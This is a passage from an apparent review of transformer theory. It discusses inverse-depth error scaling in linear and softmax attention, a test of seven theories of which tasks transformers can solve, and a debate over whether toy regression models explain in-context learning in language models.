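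Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, study many layers on Gaussian prompts of this kind. The input variances $\lambda_k$ fall like $k^{-a}$ from one direction to the next, and the variances $\omega_k$ of the rule's coefficients fall like $k^{-b}$. For very long prompts, linear attention with $\ell$ layers predicts

$$\hat y=w^\top p(\Sigma)\,x_q,\qquad \text{with error}\quad \sum_k\lambda_k\omega_k\big(1-p(\lambda_k)\big)^2,$$

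where $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $\ell$ with $p(0)=0$. A perfect prediction requires $p=1$ at every eigenvalue. This is hardest for the smallest eigenvalues, because $p$ has to rise from 0 to 1 over a very short distance. The model therefore needs only a few layers for the directions with high variance and many more for those with low variance.

The total error over these directions falls as a power of the depth. Peng and colleagues derive the exponent $\zeta=(a+b-1)/a$ if all layers take the same step, and $2\zeta$ if the polynomial can be chosen freely. The trained models' exponents fell between these two values. For $a=b=2$, the derived values are 1.5 and 3, and the measured exponent was 1.99.

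Softmax attention solved the same task with a single layer. Peng and colleagues treat an infinitely long prompt as if it contained an exact copy of the query. The head learns very large logits, puts nearly all its weight on the matching token and copies its label. The earlier result that softmax attention becomes linear on long Gaussian prompts is consistent with this, because it holds the weights fixed while the prompt grows. But a close match is very unlikely in a realistic number of independent Gaussian tokens. In 20 isotropic dimensions, a prompt would need about 70 million tokens to contain, on average, one whose cosine similarity with the query is at least 0.9.

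To make depth matter for softmax attention too, Peng and colleagues changed the target to the average label of the two examples most similar to the query. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, because it can predict only the part of the target that does not depend on which examples are closest, and one layer is nearly enough for that. With softmax attention, the error kept falling towards a lower plateau, and the excess above the plateau was roughly proportional to $1/\ell$ for every choice of $a$ and $b$ they tested. For $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, the plateau was 0.80, compared with 9.50 for linear attention.

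The explanation is that each layer of this model makes its own prediction from the same examples, and the output is the average of these predictions. Let $E_1$ be the mean squared error of a single layer's prediction and $E_2$ the mean product of the errors of two different layers. Then the total error is

$$E_2+\frac{E_1-E_2}{\ell}.$$

If $E_1=5$ and $E_2=1$, the error is 5 with one layer, 3 with two and 1.4 with ten. The formula holds for any average of predictions. In the experiments, the values of $E_1$ and $E_2$ after training approached constants as the depth grew. Predictions also improved at similar rates along high-variance and low-variance directions, unlike in linear attention. The linear theory's prediction that the covariance determines the benefit of depth therefore does not hold for softmax attention in this task.

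Peng and colleagues found similar trends when they combined inputs and labels in one vector, gave each layer its own value matrix, or let the layers update the examples. They cite an earlier report of inverse-depth scaling in language models, but their own experiments use only synthetic tasks. They note that the mechanism may not operate in language models and that other mechanisms could produce different scaling.

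### Seven theories on the same tasks

Other theories are meant to predict which tasks a transformer can solve at all. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven of them on 19 task settings, including finding the majority symbol in a string, matching brackets, looking up an item in a list and deciding whether two points of a graph are connected. All seven theories cover inputs made of symbols or bits, not Gaussian inputs. Six concern whether suitable weights exist, and the seventh, based on how often changing a single input bit changes the answer, concerns what training can find.

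Altabaa and colleagues used each theory to predict whether each task it applies to would be "easy" or "hard". They then trained small transformers on each task, tested whether such models could handle inputs up to eight times as long as those in training, and gave the tasks to five pretrained language models without letting them write out intermediate steps. No theory matched all the results. C-RASP, which describes transformers as programs that count symbols by uniform averaging, was the most successful.

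| Test | Correct predictions by C-RASP | Correct if every task is called hard |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers, same input lengths | 16 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Small transformers, longer inputs | 13 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Pretrained language models | 12 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

For pretrained models, always predicting "hard" would have beaten all seven theories. The models solved only two of the 17 settings at the largest size, so correctly predicting that a setting is hard is weak evidence for a theory.

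Many of the predictions were wrong because the theory left out a feature of attention. Theories in which a head selects a single token predict that transformers cannot find a majority, but small transformers learned to do so. C-RASP allows averaging but no selection by content, so it wrongly predicts that a single induction step is hard. Altabaa and colleagues prove that a softmax head of width proportional to $m$ can solve a retrieval task for which a C-RASP program needs size at least of order $2^m/m$. The infinite-prompt limit for Gaussian tokens also leaves out selection, since the query no longer selects tokens in that limit.

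Other failures came from training. On the parity task, which asks whether the number of ones is odd or even, small transformers stayed close to chance even on their training examples. They also failed to learn whether a graph contains a given edge, but succeeded when training gave feedback on every edge instead of only on the final answer. Theories that only describe which weights exist cannot explain these failures. Gradient-flow results do address training, but so far mostly for much simpler tasks.

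Success in a small transformer also did not guarantee success in a pretrained one. Small models learned to find majorities in long inputs, but the language models failed at the largest size. The language models could, however, check for an edge, which the small ones could not. GPT-5 solved most of the settings when it could reason step by step, but the seven theories describe only a single pass through the network.

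### The dispute over solvable models

Simon and colleagues defend simple models as a source of mechanisms to look for. They accept that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but argue that understanding the parts is useful before then. One of their main examples is a theory of very wide networks that gives a rule for scaling the learning rate and initial weights with width, so that engineers can tune a small transformer and reuse the settings in a larger one. With this scaling, the best learning rate setting stayed nearly constant across widths in transformers trained on text, as the theory predicts. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

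They also point to evidence that networks with different architectures and training data learn similar internal representations. If many systems share a behaviour, its explanation should depend mainly on what they have in common, and a result from one system is more likely to hold in another. But the degree of similarity depends on how it is measured, and researchers do not yet know how widely the similarity holds.

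Shen and colleagues object that training on regression prompts differs from pretraining in important ways. A regression model is trained and tested on the same family of tasks, always in the same format. A language model learns to predict the next word of varied text, and its ability to learn from examples emerges without explicit training for it. They argue that using the term "in-context learning" for both is misleading. They are open to simple models but want the data and training to be close enough to real pretraining for the conclusions to carry over.

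Simon and colleagues partly agree. They write that much of deep learning theory has relied on highly simplified data, which leaves a gap between its predictions and practice. They list a theory of natural data among the open problems. Some critics want a theory of data instead of a theory of learning, and Simon and colleagues reply that both are necessary.

The two sides also differ in what they count as evidence. Simon and colleagues count a calculation as progress if it agrees with a simple, repeatable experiment, even one on a toy model. Shen and colleagues require evidence from models pretrained on natural data, which should produce similar outputs and react similarly to changes such as reordering the examples. Altabaa and colleagues judge a theory by how well it predicts results on a broad set of tasks, especially results that nobody used to construct it. They add that a theory can correctly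 predict a failure but explain it wrongly, as with parity, where several theories attribute the failure to the architecture but the main obstacle seems to be training.

The close match between Lu and colleagues' learning curves and their simulations is good evidence for the formulas but little evidence about language models. To support a claim about language models, researchers need a prediction they can test in them. The Gaussian theory predicts, for example, that the effective number of tokens is $Le^{-s^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logits. Both quantities are easy to measure in a pretrained model. The formula should often fail for heads with an attention sink. If the first token receives 90% of the attention weight, the effective number is at most about 1.2, however long the prompt is.
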